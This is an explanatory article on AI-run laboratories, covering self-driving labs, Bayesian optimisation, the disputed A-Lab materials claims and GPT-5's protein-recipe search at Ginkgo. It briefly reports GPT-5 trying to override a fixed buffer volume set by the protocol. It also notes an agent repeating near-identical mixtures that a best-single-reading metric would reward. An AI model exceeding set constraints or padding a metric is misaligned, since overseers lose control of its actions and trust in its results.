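# Research laboratories run by AI: experiments, funding and intellectual property without human managers

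## What it means for AI to run a laboratory

A laboratory run by AI is a research laboratory in which software makes the decisions a human manager would otherwise make. These decisions are of four kinds: choosing the experiments, spending the money, managing the intellectual property (the patents, licences and other rights in what the laboratory finds), and setting the goal or changing it later. No known laboratory leaves all four to software. Many leave much of the choice of experiments to it, but laboratories have handed over much less of the other three, for different reasons.

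In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment from earlier results and machines carry it out. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, trace the first published example that optimised chemical reactions to 1988, when a system using a robotic arm and a light-absorption meter raised a reaction's yield by adjusting the reaction time and the quantity of one reagent. They also distinguish the search space, meaning the variables and ranges allowed, from the selection of particular experiments within it. Software now routinely selects the experiments, but people usually still define the search space.

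People also set the goals. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that humans choose the domains in which present systems work and largely fix their instruments, materials, permitted actions and objectives in advance. An objective is the measurable quantity that a system has to increase or reduce, such as the yield of a reaction. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), who promote a rival system in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, agree that existing systems solve hard tasks inside bounded domains but do not decide which question matters.

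Software that picks experiments already spends money in a small way, because every experiment uses up reagents and instrument time, but it spends within an allowance. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that selects measurements within limits that a researcher has approved and the agent cannot change. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools or instruments.

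Only a legal person can hold a budget or own a patent. A legal person is a human being or organisation that the law allows to own property, sign contracts and be sued. Software is not one, however capable it is. A program can trigger a payment or draft a licence, but a person or an organisation must take legal responsibility for it. Patent laws across the world add a further bar by recognising only human inventors. Tobias and Wahab suspect that funding for self-driving laboratories may suffer if nobody can patent the laboratories' inventions.

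### The closed loop

Self-driving laboratories repeat a closed loop of choosing an experiment, running it, measuring the result and using that result to choose the next experiment. Before the loop can start, somebody has to put the problem into a form a machine can search. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) lists three things to define: the design space (the settings that can be changed), the constraints (limits of safety, supply or feasibility) and the objective.

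Suppose a chemist wants a higher yield from a reaction and lets the laboratory vary the temperature and the amount of catalyst. The loop, which King and Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, describe in much the same way, then runs like this:

1. The laboratory carries out a handful of starting experiments, at random settings or at ones that an expert suggests.
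2. Software fits a statistical model to the results. For any untried setting, the model gives a predicted yield and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
3. The software scores the untried settings and picks the one with the highest score.
4. It translates the choice into instructions that the equipment can execute.
5. Robots or automated instruments mix, heat and sample the reaction.
6. An instrument measures the product, and analysis software turns the signal into a yield.
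7. The new setting and its yield join the data, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The laboratory stops when the yield no longer improves, when it reaches a target or when the resources run out.

An AI system can choose every experiment in a campaign without having any say in what the campaign is for. Wakabayashi and Otsuka mention annealing, a heat treatment that can improve the crystal structure of a thin film while driving off its more volatile elements. A system whose only objective is crystal quality will favour more heat, regardless of the effect on the film's composition. Whoever wrote that objective settled the trade-off between crystal quality and composition before the first experiment, perhaps without noticing.

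### Bayesian optimisation

For steps 2 and 3, most laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, a method that predicts the results of untried experiments, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and picks the experiment most worth running. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted approach. Laboratories favour it because it reduces the number of experiments they need to run. Yu and colleagues estimate that a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 variables, and that one round of experiment can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. At that price, researchers test less than 0.1% of the feasible combinations.

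The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. It represents the range of curves that remain plausible given the measurements so far. These curves are close together near a measured point and spread apart farther away, where the uncertainty is greater.

That leaves the choice between a setting that looks good and a setting about which little is known. The literature calls the first exploitation and the second exploration, and an acquisition function combines both considerations in one score. A common one is expected improvement, which *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) credits to Jones and colleagues in 1998. It is the average amount by which a candidate experiment would beat the best result so far, with any result that falls short counting as zero. If the prediction for a candidate follows a bell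 curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and b is the best result so far, the average has an exact form, which *Bayesian Optimisation for Mixed-Variable Inputs using Value Proposals* (2022) derives:

EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The score rises with both the predicted yield and the uncertainty of that prediction.

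Suppose a reaction's best yield so far is 70%. Experiment A slightly alters the best recipe, and the model predicts 73% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Experiment B uses a solvent that nobody has tried, and the model predicts 68% with a standard deviation of 12 points.

For A, z is 1.5, and the expected improvement is 3 × 0.933 + 2 × 0.130, or about 3.1 points. For B, z is −0.17, and the expected improvement is −2 × 0.434 + 12 × 0.393, or about 3.9 points. The laboratory therefore runs B, even though B has only a 43% chance of beating the existing recipe's 70%, compared with 93% for A. When B does beat it, the average gain is about 9 points, compared with about 3 for A.

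The result depends on the uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 12, B would score 2.3 and the laboratory would run A first. If the laboratory runs B and gets 55%, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes, so A probably ranks first in the next round.

The formula does not account for cost. If B cost twice as much as A, a ranking by expected improvement per dollar would put A ahead. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend cost-aware versions of the method where the price of experiments varies, for example where a cheap proxy measurement can screen candidates before an expensive test. These versions get more out of a given budget, but they do not calculate how large the budget should be or whether the money would do more good in another project.

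### Fixed automation, self-driving laboratories and agents

Many automated laboratories have no feedback loop. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) describes a range from single instruments, such as liquid dispensers, to workcells, in which robotic transport and scheduling software join several instruments into one pipeline. A workcell can run for days with little human labour, but a person sets the sequence of steps beforehand, and the results don't change it. King makes the same distinction, counting an automated laboratory as self-driving only when the selection and interpretation of experiments are part of a feedback loop.

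The forerunner was Adam, a robot scientist that King's team reported in 2009. It formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them with its own robotics and identified three genes for an enzyme that helps make the amino acid lysine. Adam started from a detailed model of yeast metabolism supplied by its builders, and Tobias and Wahab recall a warning from the time that the accuracy of Adam's conclusions depended on that model.

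In an agent-run laboratory, an agent controls the experimental loop. The optimiser in an ordinary self-driving laboratory chooses values for a fixed set of variables. An agent can also read papers, draw up a procedure, use other software (including a Bayesian optimiser) and revise the plan when something unexpected happens. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to remove a dye from wastewater. A planning agent searched the literature and its own record of past experiments, an optimiser proposed settings from more than 200 million possible combinations, and a two-armed robot operated conventional instruments. Over 15 rounds, the share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%, which corresponds to 98.5% less residual dye. Chen and colleagues report that the system planned, carried out and refined the experiments without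 human intervention. The integration is impressive, but the system was tested on one chemical process with a clear number to improve, and people set the task.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents across several fields, attributes much of the actual autonomy in laboratories to reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments, machine-readable samples and error-handling software. According to the review, language models contribute less than the word "agent" suggests. They make the equipment easier to instruct and bring in outside knowledge, but they depend on this engineering. The review treats laboratories as some of the clearest evidence that agents can affect the physical world, but it found no laboratory agent that could work unattended as a general scientist.

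The agent and the machines it controls can be in different buildings and have different owners. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that takes its instructions remotely, as software, and sells its capacity to subscribers. Technicians do the tasks too awkward to automate. Tobias and Wahab describe SAMPLE, a system in which an agent at a university laboratory designed enzymes and sent commands to the commercial cloud laboratory Strateos, whose robots assembled the genes and tested the proteins. SAMPLE found enzyme variants that withstood at least 12 °C more heat than the starting ones, after searching less than 2% of the possible combinations. Strateos has since closed its public subscription service. An agent that rents its laboratory needs very little capital, but it needs a paying customer's account and can lose access to its equipment when the supplier changes its business.

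### Five levels of autonomy

Researchers commonly grade self-driving laboratories on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* explicitly compared the investigator to the driver and the laboratory equipment to the vehicle. Tobias and Wahab describe the five levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Name | What the laboratory does | What people do |
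|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assisted operation | Single tasks, such as dispensing liquids or analysing data | Plan the work and connect the tasks |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | At least one intellectual step, such as generating a protocol | Direct the research and carry out the remaining steps |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Whole cycles of experiment and routine interpretation | Supply the hypotheses and deal with anomalies |
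| 4 | High autonomy | Writes protocols, runs experiments, draws conclusions and revises hypotheses | Supply the initial hypotheses, goals and plans |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The entire scientific method | Set high-level goals, maintain and restock the equipment |

Tobias and Wahab put most present systems at level 3, a few at level 4 and none at level 5, but papers don't always apply the levels consistently. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) places the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in California, at level 4. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which proposes a scale for national research facilities, cites the same laboratory as a demonstration of level 5.

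A high grade is also weak evidence that a system is versatile or robust. Fox and Martens find that autonomous platforms built for one objective can seldom be used for another without re-engineering, and that clogs, precipitates and contamination can stop machines in situations an experienced technician could handle. Wu and colleagues also criticize designs that assume near-perfect automation. In their work, people steered a robotic arm remotely to finish an interrupted transfer, replace a missing vial holder and pick up a dropped vial. Fox and Martens conclude that a well-run workcell at level 2 of their own, slightly different scale may be worth more to a shared facility than a fragile prototype at level 4.

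All five levels grade experimental work and leave out money and ownership, which is the larger limitation when asking who runs a laboratory. A laboratory could rise from level 1 to level 5 without gaining any authority over a bank account or a patent. Even at level 5, according to Tobias and Wahab, a human manager sets the high-level goals. King's own scale comes a little closer to addressing the question, since at its fourth level people specify the resources along with the goals, the ethical limits and the points of review.

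*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about a language model for mathematics and search, includes a five-level scale for AI research that mentions budgets. A level 3 system designs routine experiments but refers budget changes to humans. A level 4 system plans and runs successive experiments under given resource limits. Only a level 5 system allocates resources itself, and it still does so "within operating constraints".

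## The A-Lab and the dispute over its new materials

The A-Lab, which researchers have graded at both level 4 and level 5 of autonomy, makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023 its team, led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder, reported in Nature that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists disputed this within days. In January 2026 the team reduced the count to 36 out of 57 and explained that the materials were not necessarily new to science. The lab's software had chosen most of the experiments and judged which ones succeeded, and much of the dispute is about those judgments.

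### From a database to a powder

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose their targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. They looked for compounds that the database listed only as theoretical and that calculations predicted to be stable, or very nearly so. A compound is stable in this sense if no mixture of other compounds made from the same elements would have a lower energy.

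The team then excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, along with any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a set of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates. Because the A-Lab handles its samples in open air, the team needed materials that would remain stable in it, and calculations suggested that 146 of the candidates would. The team selected 57 of these, all with starting powders that were easy to obtain.

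For each target, software proposed up to five recipes. A model trained on published procedures selected ingredients used to make similar known materials, much as a chemist would start from a related compound. A second model suggested the furnace temperature.

Robots did the rest. The first station weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, and dried the slurry in crucibles. A robotic arm loaded the crucibles into one of four furnaces, which held them at the chosen temperature for four hours. Another arm took the cooled samples to a third station, which ground them up and measured them by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, and the pattern of peaks depends on how its atoms are arranged.

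A neural network compared each pattern with simulated patterns of known compounds and of the target. A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals in the sample until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The refinement also estimates how much of each compound the powder contains. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the software stopped working on that target.

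Otherwise, a program called ARROWS3 planned new recipes. It relied on two chemical rules rather than Bayesian optimisation. The first is that solids tend to react two at a time, and the second is that a good route avoids intermediate compounds that would release little energy when they react to form the target. With the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, early recipes produced intermediates that would release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom in the final step. ARROWS3 found a route through a different intermediate that would release 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70%. The program also recorded the 88 reactions it identified and used them to skip recipes whose outcome it could infer.

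The A-Lab carried out 353 experiments, or about 21 a day. By the corrected count, it made 36 of the 57 targets (63%), although only 30% of the individual recipes worked. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 30 of the 36, so most of the success came from making good use of published chemistry. ARROWS3 improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to produce at all.

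### What people fixed in advance

People chose the 57 targets, the permitted ingredients and the 50% threshold for success. They also fixed the four-hour heating time and wrote the two chemical rules into ARROWS3. These decisions limited what the laboratory could achieve. Of the 17 targets it failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Chemists usually deal with this by grinding the product again and heating it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the A-Lab could not regrind samples. When the team did this by hand, two more targets formed.

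People also loaded the vials and powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with equipment faults. The A-Lab had a fault rate of about 3.9% across all stations over a year and a half. When the automated refinement fitted a pattern badly, researchers analysed the pattern themselves, so the published results relied partly on human judgement.

### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, posted his objections on X soon after publication and sent a letter to Nature. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he argued that some of the calculated X-ray patterns were completely different from the measured ones. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full reanalysis, which appeared in PRX Energy in March 2024.

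That reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), covered 43 compounds: the 41 that the A-Lab team had first reported and the two that it had finished by hand. Leeman, Liu and colleagues looked most closely at the 36 in which the target supposedly made up most of the sample, and found at least one of four faults in 35 of them.

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
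|---|---|
| The calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one too badly to prove anything | 18 |
| The structure fitted to the data differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but the compound had already been reported | 3 |

The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the calcium iron phosphate that ARROWS3 had improved. Leeman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that none of the 43 materials was new when the paper came out. They believed that the A-Lab had misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known.

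The most common fault concerns atomic disorder. In an ordered crystal that contains both magnesium and nickel, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the two metals share positions at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a position. As a result, a familiar disordered compound can have an ordered version in the database that looks like a material nobody has made.

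X-ray data can sometimes distinguish the ordered and disordered forms of a compound. The A-Lab was trying to make an ordered form of Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, and chemists had reported a disordered form in 1995. A peak near 18.4 degrees should be 59% as strong as the tallest peak in the pattern for the ordered form, but 33% as strong for the disordered form. The ordered model fitted to the A-Lab's data greatly overestimated this peak, which is good evidence against the ordered form. A careful reader of the pattern would have noticed the mismatch.

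In other cases the data cannot settle the question. One target contained lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered forms have nearly identical patterns, which better software could not tell apart. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide. This removes the reason for thinking that the ordered form was there, though it doesn't prove that it was absent.

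Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material has to rule out the known materials that could explain the same data. They also object to the 50% threshold, since chemists normally need a nearly pure sample to establish a new compound's composition. They acknowledge that having to reconstruct the measured patterns from the published graphs weakens their own analysis, and they do not present their fits as definitive. This weakness matters less for the disordered compounds, where the case rests mainly on earlier publications and the physics of X-ray scattering.

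The problem may extend well beyond the A-Lab. Google DeepMind reported up to 2.2 million predicted crystals at about the same time, and Leeman and colleagues noticed similar cases in the small part of its database they looked at.

### The reply and the correction

Ceder responded to Palgrave's first objections in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he published additional data, which he argued confirmed that the laboratory had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair answer to the complaint about crude fits, but it doesn't address the complaint about novelty, and the paper was then titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

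The *Author Correction* came more than two years later. In it, Szymanski and colleagues state that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the title. They also dropped one compound they had mistakenly included in the training data, then reanalysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive because other known compounds could account for the same X-ray patterns. Reviewers for *Nature* assessed the new analysis.

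Leeman and colleagues examined a different set of 36 compounds, which includes the two that the A-Lab team finished by hand and the one that it later dropped.

The correction also doesn't establish that the compounds are new, which the critics had disputed. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the sample contains either the ordered version or a partly disordered one, so a compound among the 36 confirmed could still be a disordered material that chemists have known for decades. They acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The work still shows that software and robots can make compounds without being given their recipes, which is useful. But it attracted attention in 2023 as the discovery of dozens of new materials, and the evidence doesn't support that.

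### When the software that chooses also judges

Suppose a laboratory wants to make compound T, but its software can't distinguish T from a by-product, K. At 700 °C the powder contains 40% T and 10% K. At 900 °C it contains 5% T and 85% K. The software counts both compounds as T and reports yields of 50% and 90%, so it runs its next experiments close to 900 °C, where there is hardly any T. Every new result seems to confirm that hotter is better. Repeating the measurements doesn't help, because the software makes the same mistake each time.

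Random measurement errors would do less harm, because readings that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low average out over many experiments. Here the laboratory keeps gathering data about the wrong compound, and faster robots would only speed this up. A laboratory that also set its budget by measured success would spend more money on the same mistake.

The A-Lab's design is vulnerable to this kind of error in two ways. If the software wrongly reports that the target makes up more than half of a sample, the A-Lab stops looking for a recipe that works. If the software misidentifies an intermediate, a false reaction enters the shared records and can lead ARROWS3 to skip good recipes, including recipes for other targets. For at least four targets, the software recorded a success on evidence that the A-Lab team later judged inconclusive.

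The obvious safeguard is a check that uses different data. The A-Lab's two analysis programs both worked from the same X-ray pattern, so neither could make up for information missing from it. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who considered the A-Lab's approach worth publishing, told Chemistry World that a knowledgeable person would have to check the results until software could account for different atoms sharing a position.

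That safeguard depends on having enough knowledgeable people. Da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) warn in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* that scientists who train in automated laboratories may never get the hands-on experience needed to notice wrong results. Their article is an opinion piece and does not measure this loss of skill, but the A-Lab case shows how much can depend on such experience. Palgrave had decades of experience in X-ray crystallography when he spotted the errors.

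### Since the A-Lab paper

The A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets the results and proposes the next round of experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that people still set the direction of the research, and that a graduate student gets an alert at night when a rack jams or a sample spills. The A-Lab's developers have also built a version for materials that air would damage. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes how this system makes and measures powders without exposing them to air, while an agent designs experiments on a family of lithium compounds.

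PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory at North Carolina State University, avoids much of the A-Lab's difficulty because its objective is easier to measure. Milad Abolhasani's team published the work in Nature Communications in May 2026. The laboratory makes nanoplatelets, which are sheet-like crystals a few billionths of a metre thick, and tries to make them emit brighter light. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, each recipe runs in a tiny droplet flowing through the system. Instruments analyse the droplet automatically, and software uses the result to adjust the proportions of ingredients, the temperature or the reaction time for the next one.

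PoLARIS carried out 120 experiments in 12 hours, an average of one every six minutes. The A-Lab took more than an hour per experiment, but the two speeds are not directly comparable because it baked several grams of powder at a time. More importantly, an instrument can measure brightness directly, whereas the A-Lab's software had to infer from a pattern of peaks which compound the lab had made. A brightness reading can still be misleading if a by-product also emits light, and it can't establish that a material is new.

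NC State describes the best nanoplatelets as the brightest in their class among safer materials, meaning those free of lead and other heavy metals. The software was responsible for the brightness, but the researchers had ruled out lead when they chose the ingredients before the first experiment.

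## GPT-5 at Ginkgo's robotic laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment that, like PoLARIS, used light measurements to improve recipes, but on a much larger scale. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a glowing protein, and robots at Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston prepared and measured them. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six months. The materials for the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and it produced 27% more protein per litre.

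### Making protein without cells

Manufacturers usually make a protein by putting its gene into living cells and growing them. Cell-free protein synthesis instead uses lysate, a liquid taken from broken-open bacteria that contains their protein-making machinery. Technicians add DNA encoding the desired protein, amino acids, salts, an energy source and the building blocks of RNA, and the lysate makes the protein in a tube within a day.

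Cell-free protein synthesis is useful for trying out many proteins quickly, but it is expensive and hard to improve. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the ingredients interact so much that it is often unclear whether a change will help or hurt. The team used superfolder green fluorescent protein, an engineered jellyfish protein, because its glow shows how much of the protein a mixture has made.

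The objective was to reduce the cost of the mixture per gram of protein it yields. A litre of the published recipe costs $1,676 and yields 2.4 grams, or $698 per gram. Cheaper ingredients or a higher yield can reduce this figure.

### One round

GPT-5 designed its experiments one plate at a time. A plate is a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells, and each design had to specify 78 mixtures in four copies each. The remaining wells held controls and known amounts of the protein for calibration. GPT-5 had a list of ingredients with their concentrations and prices, but it controlled only 11 of the 20 microlitres in each well. The protocol reserved the other nine for lysate, DNA and a basic buffer.

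A validation program then checked whether the laboratory could run the design, rejecting plates that called for unavailable ingredients, impossible volumes or too few copies. Because some designs failed this check, the team generated twice as many as it needed. For the first three rounds, it ranked the remaining designs by asking another language model to criticise them in the role of a senior scientist. Designs with good and bad scores both produced top mixtures, so the team chose designs at random for two rounds and then switched to a scoring guide written by human experts.

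Ginkgo's software converted each plate design into instructions for the robots. The laboratory consists of carts that each hold one instrument and a robotic arm, and a track carries plates between the carts. The machines dispensed the ingredients and kept the plates at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours. A reader measured the glow in each well, and software converted the measurements to grams of protein per litre and sent the results to GPT-5.

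GPT-5 analysed the data, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next batch. These steps took about an hour per cycle, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The entries covered trends, odd results and new hypotheses, and some led to changes in how the laboratory worked. In early entries, GPT-5 criticised the variation between copies of the same mixture, which exceeded 40% of the average on some plates. Ginkgo's staff reformulated several stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

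GPT-5 also suggested so many new ingredients that the team asked it to rank them. Staff bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without example recipes or earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | It had the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | It could use some of the ingredients it had suggested |
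| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | It gained internet access, a computer, the study behind the $698 recipe and fuller data; staff improved the DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | The approach stayed much the same |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts' criteria determined which designs to run |

These plates total 480 of the more than 580 in the whole project. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures for the six rounds, although their counts for the individual rounds add up to 28,008. The rounds took six months. Scientific American gives two months, which is how long the last three rounds took.

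### A negative volume of water

When the team offered GPT-5 new ingredients, it included so many in one design that they exceeded the planned volume. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model specified a negative amount of water. If the other liquids come to 21 microlitres, for example, adding −1 microlitre of water gives the required total of 20. Ginkgo's staff ran the experiments anyway, with slightly more liquid than planned.

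Smith and colleagues give a different account of what is probably the same incident. In their version, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the total came to more than 20 microlitres. The team then updated the validation program to catch the error. In both accounts, a physically impossible design passed validation because the program did not check for that fault.

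Smith and colleagues found only one other plate with a fundamental flaw among the 480. GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only glucose and ribose. Two bad plates is a good record, but it is partly due to the validation program, which had already removed the faulty designs it could detect.

### Who decided what

People from the two companies chose the problem. Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that they considered several before settling on cell-free protein synthesis. The companies also chose dollars per gram as the objective and decided that GPT-5 would design mixtures but not the robots' procedures, which Ginkgo's staff wrote.

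Staff made the lysate, prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and monitored the laboratory remotely. The paper lists more than 40 current or former Ginkgo employees among its authors. GPT-5 could suggest ingredients, which gave it some influence over its search space, but people decided which ones to buy.

GPT-5 searched for a cheaper recipe, while OpenAI and Ginkgo paid for the search and controlled its cost by setting the number of plates. Smith and colleagues do not report what the search cost, so it is impossible to tell whether the saving justified the expense.

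OpenAI later gave a newer model, GPT-5.4, more freedom. It connected the model to an automated chemistry laboratory run by the company Molecule.one and had it work toward an open-ended goal in medicinal chemistry, though people still set the goal.

### How good is the result?

The $422 figure comes from tests in which staff remade the best mixtures by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where the liquid gets more oxygen and usually yields much more protein. The $422 mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but 0.29 in the robots' plates. At the plate yield, the same ingredients cost about $4,400 per gram of protein. The comparison with the $698 recipe is still reasonable, because that recipe was also tested in tubes. Another mixture, which cost $430 per gram in tubes, did better in plates, with 0.72 grams per litre, although its results varied widely.

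The recipe used for comparison came from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, where Olsen and colleagues tested more than 1,200 formulations for *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (2025). Smith and colleagues calculated the $698 from the Stanford team's published figures and did not remake the recipe with Ginkgo's lysate, so some of the difference in output could come from the lysate. A lucky measurement is less likely to explain the difference, because six of GPT-5's mixtures cost between $422 and $470.

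Much of the saving also follows from people's decision to use less lysate and DNA, which account for more than 90% of the Stanford recipe's cost. In Ginkgo's protocol, lysate made up 25% of the mixture instead of 30%, and the concentration of DNA was about 40% lower. Based on the published figures, a litre of the $422 mixture costs about $1,280, roughly $390 less than a litre of the Stanford one, and lysate and DNA account for about $330 of that difference. At the Stanford yield, this mixture would have cost about $535 per gram of protein, and the higher yield accounts for the rest of the saving. GPT-5 found mixtures that produced more protein from less lysate and DNA. It also more than halved the cost of the other ingredients, from $60 to $26 per gram of protein.

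The evidence that the gain carries over to other proteins is weak. Smith and colleagues tried one of the top mixtures on 12 others. A standard laboratory test detected six, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The team did not report costs for these proteins or compare the mixture with the Stanford recipe, which had produced 15 therapeutically relevant products, including full-length antibodies. OpenAI acknowledges that it has shown the improvement on only one protein and one cell-free system.

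The work has still led to a commercial product, Ginkgo Bioworks' *CFPS Economy kit*, regardless of who would count as the inventor of the mixture. The company claims that the kit produces over 40% more protein per dollar than its standard kit. In March 2026, Ginkgo also opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers, at prices from $39 per run, which makes it more important to screen incoming orders.

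### Better ingredients or better reasoning?

The largest improvement came in round 4, when GPT-5 received new tools and the Stanford study, and Ginkgo improved the DNA and lysate. Because these changes happened at the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed. Buntz reports that Jewett told Nature the resulting recipe was "broadly similar" to his own and that it was hard to know how much his laboratory's published work had helped.

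The best evidence for GPT-5's reasoning is in its earlier notebook entries. The reaction needs the building blocks of RNA, which are expensive in ready-to-use form. Before it had seen the Stanford study, GPT-5 suggested supplying cheaper precursors with ribose and potassium phosphate instead. The same substitution was central to the Stanford team's saving. GPT-5 may have drawn on older publications, but it did identify which knowledge was relevant.

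Its explanations of the results need more caution. In round 6, mixtures containing spermidine, a cheap additive, typically yielded about twice as much protein as those without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures contained spermidine, and those mixtures may have yielded more for other reasons.

Smith and colleagues' experiment shows that GPT-5 can run a successful search. They did not compare it with another method given the same ingredients and number of plates, as a fair test would. Bayesian optimisation might have found equally good mixtures with fewer experiments.

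### Language models and Bayesian optimisation

A language model starts with knowledge from millions of documents, while a standard Bayesian optimiser starts with almost no information about the problem. The language model's advantage should shrink as results come in, if the optimiser learns from them faster.

In 2025 there was good reason to doubt that language models learned from experimental results at all. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had agents choose experiments on genes and molecules, then randomly shuffled the results the agents received. Shuffling should hurt the performance of an agent that learns from results, but these agents did just as well as they had with the real ones. They apparently relied on prior knowledge, and classical methods consistently beat them.

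Newer models are better at using earlier results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested this again with searches for genes that affect a cell in a particular way. Every language model tested did worse without the results of earlier rounds, so the models were using them. A system trained specifically to learn from such results still did better than the general-purpose models.

Prior knowledge helps only if it fits the problem. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), which is mainly about improving computer code, concludes that language models exploit familiar knowledge well but are weak at open-ended search. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a test on a mathematical function with no clues about its shape. Expected improvement and another standard rule made steady progress, while the language model's was slower and more erratic. However, that model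 was Llama 3.3, which is far behind current ones.

A more recent comparison favours the language model. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares Bayesian optimisation with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, using the same robot for both. The task was to mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water so that the liquid absorbed light like a target sample at three wavelengths. Each method had one run of 48 mixtures for each of three targets. The agent was given only unnamed inputs and outputs, with no indication that the task involved colour, and it could write and run its own analysis code.

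| Target | Mixtures needed by Bayesian optimisation | Mixtures needed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The agent began with an equal mixture of the four liquids and then tried each liquid alone. It fitted various curves to the results and used the curves to choose the next mixtures. It had access to Bayesian optimisation software but never used it. The language model cost $20.83 for all three runs, much less than many laboratory experiments cost.

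One run per target is too few to establish a general advantage, and Qin and colleagues say that more experiments may be needed. The Bayesian optimiser chose its first 12 mixtures at random, while the agent matched two of the targets within 12 mixtures, so a better-planned start might have narrowed the gap. On target 2, Bayesian optimisation took longer to get within the margin of error but ended with about half the agent's error.

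The agent also wasted experiments by repeating nearly identical mixtures after it had concluded that the remaining error was measurement noise. These repeats could improve its score only through a lucky reading. A laboratory that judged success by the best single measurement would reward such repeats.

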